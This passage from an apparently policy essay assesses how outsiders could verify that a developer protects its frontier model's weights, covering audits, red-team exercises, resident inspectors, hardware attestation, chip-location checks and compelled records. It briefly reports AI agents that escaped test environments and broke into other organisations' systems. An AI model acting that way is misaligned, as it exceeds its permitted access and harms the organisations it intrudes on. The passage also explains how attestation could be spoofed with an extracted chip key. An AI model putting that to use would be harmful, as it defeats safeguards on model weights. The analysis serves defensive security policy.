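| Hired attackers | Whether particular routes to the weights work, and who notices | Past thefts and untried routes | Around $1 million for an SL3 attacker | Firms sell the service, but there is no common specification |
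| Resident government staff | Whether daily practice matches the written rules | Activity on systems they don't know about | Salaries, vetting and secure offices | Needs the company's consent or a new law |

The auditors' access matters more than who they are. If they see only documents, they can offer at most the Pentagon's middle level of confidence. With access to the storage systems, they could search for copies of Heron's weights that appear on no list. A search by hash would find exact copies but miss one that an engineer had converted to a smaller number format, because every hash would change. The auditors should therefore also look for any very large file that nobody can explain. That could turn up the forgotten copy on the test server, which would not appear in any access log.

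A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has a conflict of interest, because it can choose a lenient one. Advice about auditing can involve conflicts too. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among security priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and attack exercises to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the ranking. The paper discloses these ties, and RAND had it examined by reviewers with no such interest. The recommendation still seems sensible, but a government should not let the firms that sell audits write the standard by themselves.

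Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, avoid part of this problem. They are independent organisations with long-term government sponsors. The Federation of American Scientists argues that they would have no stake in an assessment's outcome, because their agreements restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers for money. They already have secure facilities and technical staff. The federation wants them to assess the government's tests of AI capability, not the protection of weights, but the same arguments apply to both.

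The centres are less independent of the government. In the federation's proposal, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. A centre that relies on the department for work may be reluctant to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. It would have less reason to be lenient about a private company's locks and logs, so checking weight security may suit these centres better than the job the federation proposes.

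Hired attackers can provide the most convincing evidence that a policy is inadequate, by getting a decoy file out of the building. They can't tell whether someone else has already taken the real file. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked specifications for top-tier attack exercises second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness. Without a specification, two developers can both report that they passed an exercise even if one team of attackers had a week and the other had six months.

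Resident inspectors, by contrast, can see how a site runs from day to day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compares AI labs to private nuclear facilities. Arnold proposes government-audited data centres for the riskiest models and security clearances for the people who work on them. An inspector based at Heron's developer could walk into the server room on any working day and ask why a door was propped open. But inspectors who stay for years may become friendly with the people they watch, so a government would probably want to rotate them.

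The government's existing access to developers is a weak basis for outside checks. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover every leading company or provide for public transparency about the tests. Access to a model through a service also reveals almost nothing about who can copy its weights.

### A chip that reports its own software

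Human assessors see a data centre only on the days they visit, while hardware attestation could check every machine each time it loads the weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. Some of Nvidia's AI chips offer one under the name confidential computing.

For Heron, the process would go roughly as follows:

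1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key inside each chip and certifies the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. The developer stores Heron's weights only in encrypted form. A separate key server holds the decryption key.
3. When a machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it is about to run. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
4. The key server sends the chip a new random number.
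5. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together and returns them. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an old answer.
6. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
7. If both are in order, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.

If an engineer removed Heron's safeguards, the software's measurement would change and the server would not release the key. If every approved version of the software also writes a log entry for each request, any machine that can decrypt the weights should also keep a log. Attestation can therefore support a claim that the log is complete, which a tamper-evident log can't do alone.

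The measurement has to cover settings as well as code. If a measurement had left out the flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers and logging on some traffic, the chip would have signed the same approved value whether the safeguards were on or off.

A correct measurement also identifies the software without showing that it is secure. If the approved version contains a flaw that lets an intruder read the weights from memory, every chip will correctly attest that it is running that version. Someone has to examine each version before it goes on the approved list, and whoever controls the list controls access to the weights. A developer that wants to convince a regulator should therefore let an outsider approve each change to the list, or at least let the outsider keep a copy.

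Attestation protects only encrypted copies, and it can't tell whether a customer is using a borrowed account.

### Trust in the chip maker, and in the walls

Scher and Thiergart argue that the signing key is the weak point in chips that report their own location, and the same argument applies here. Someone who extracted the key from one chip could write a program that impersonated that chip. The program would sign the approved measurement, receive the decryption key and give the attacker Heron's weights, while the key server recorded a normal start-up.

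The chip maker could do the same without extracting anything, by certifying a key for a chip that doesn't exist. It has strong commercial reasons not to, but a government might compel it to, or a spy on its staff might do it secretly. With attestation, an outsider who used to trust the developer also has to trust the chip maker and the factory.

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. People with physical access to the machines pose the greatest danger. Arnold cites a Gladstone AI report describing an attack that reconstructed a small AI model's architecture from the power consumption of the hardware running it. The attack shows that a chip can leak information about a model without anyone logging in, though an architecture is worth much less than the weights and a small model is an easier target than a large one.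 A developer that relies on attestation still needs guards, locked racks and a record of who opened them.

A secure weight module, the device that RAND wants for SL5, would go further. It would accept prompts and return answers but have no command for exporting the weights, so an administrator with every password could misuse the model but not copy it.

FlexHEG, a related design that Scher and Thiergart describe, puts a secure processor beside an ordinary AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, then fitted to existing chips.

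Those two years have passed, and secure modules still seem to be some way off. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked building a secure module eighth in importance, and putting confidential computing into use fourth. Such a module is harder to engineer than those that guard banks' encryption keys. A key may be only 32 bytes long, whereas Heron's weights are a terabyte, so they would be spread across several chips and the module would have to protect the links between them too.

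A module also wouldn't protect the weights during training, when they change constantly and engineers save copies in case something goes wrong. Unless the training chips and saved copies had the same protection, a thief could take the weights before they went into the module. Modules look most useful for weights that a developer sends to many sites where it can't supervise the staff, such as the telephone company's data centre in the earlier example.

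### When the other government is checking

All of these methods are harder to use when whoever needs convincing doesn't trust the developer's government. China would have little reason to accept an American research centre's word about Heron, or a signature from a chip designed by an American company. An American official would have just as little reason to accept the Chinese equivalents.

Scher and Thiergart study this situation, assuming that states may try to cheat and have plenty of money to do so. They focus on agreements to limit AI development, but several of the methods would also help check where a restricted model is running.

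The simplest outside check is to send inspectors to count the AI chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they agreed to it. The alternative is to locate each chip by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away, but nothing can make it seem nearer unless somebody has extracted its cryptographic key and put it in another device.

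Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips have been used for. A data centre would keep a register of its work, and inspectors would verify as much of it as they could, for example by rerunning some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. A site with 10,000 chips, for instance, has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If inspectors can account for 20 million, 1.6 million remain unexplained. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second per chip, that is enough for about 2.3×10^24 operations, far below the 10^26 threshold in the American export rule, so the site can't have secretly trained a model of that size by itself.

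The same unexplained 1.6 million chip-hours do not rule out unauthorized access. If one copy of Heron runs on 16 chips, they would keep it running for 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. Using a stolen model takes so little computation compared with training one that this kind of accounting could prove compliance with a limit on training and still miss an illicit copy completely.

To monitor how a model is used, Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep its weights inside a data centre, and closely monitoring that data centre. This limits the monitoring to one building, but it works only if the weights have never been anywhere else.

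States might also want to test each other's models without the testers seeing the weights or the developer seeing the test questions. A trusted execution environment could allow this by running only code that both sides had approved. The hardware could also confirm that the weights under test were the same as those in use, which would stop a developer from submitting one model and running another. This would be useful within one country as well. An American developer might be more willing to let the NSA test a model if the agency never held a copy.

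Most of the technical methods need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for them. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new hardware, to be effective for a wide range of claims. The MORSECORP case lends that some support, although a whistleblower who reports to a foreign government takes a much greater risk than one who sues under American law.

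### Records that a government can demand

Audits and attestation mostly depend on a developer agreeing to them. Investigators with legal powers can demand records that a company would rather keep private. MORSECORP corrected its score only after investigators demanded its records.

The US Federal Trade Commission sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A demand about incidents would probably cover a theft of weights that the company knew about. It might not cover storage logs from a quarter in which the company had noticed nothing, and an outsider would need those logs to check whether a theft had gone undetected. The agency enforces consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive practices, so its best route to such logs may be to investigate a public security claim that it suspects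 is false.

The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can investigate and fine developers under the AI Act's security duty. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps this month. The investigations would concern AI agents that got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Records of what left those environments might also show something about weight security, but no public account indicates that the Commission or the American agency has asked for weight-access logs.

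If a federal contract for an AI service set out specific protections for the model's weights, a developer that knowingly lied about them to get paid could face a False Claims Act case like MORSECORP's. A court can award three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. An engineer who knew the truth would also have a financial reason to report it; MORSECORP's whistleblower received more than 18% of the settlement. This approach would need no new law, only a carefully written contract, but it would not apply to a developer that refused to sell to the government on those terms.

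A subpoena can't produce a log that never existed or that the company deleted on schedule months earlier. A legal duty to keep certain records would make later demands much more useful. Compelling records is also slow. The government investigated MORSECORP for more than two years, and in that time an open-weight model might overtake the one that a tier was meant to protect.

### Inspectors as a route to theft

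Developers can reasonably object that every outsider they let in is another person who could steal something. The contractors who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview and the theft of METR's access key support that objection. The Pentagon's failure to check its assessors properly suggests that a government can't be relied on to vet inspectors well either.

Suppose each of the 12 engineers who can read Heron's weights has an independent 0.5% chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 6%. Adding six inspectors with the same access and the same chance of stealing them raises it to nearly 9%. To bring it back to about 6%, the inspections would have to cut each person's chance of a successful theft by about a third, to roughly 0.33%.

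That might be achievable, but inspectors rarely need to read the weights. They can compare logs, search for unexplained copies and watch an attack on a decoy without the decryption key. They can work on the developer's computers, under the same two-person rule as its engineers, with their actions logged.

An audit report may be a greater security risk than the inspector who writes it, because a thorough one lists the weak points in a developer's defences and would be valuable to a thief. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises that developers can responsibly leave details such as security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them.

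A regulator that collected full reports from every developer would create a single target worth more than any one company's files. It could avoid much of this risk by reading the reports on site and keeping only its verdict and a hash of each report. If a dispute arose, the developer would have to produce a report that matched the hash.
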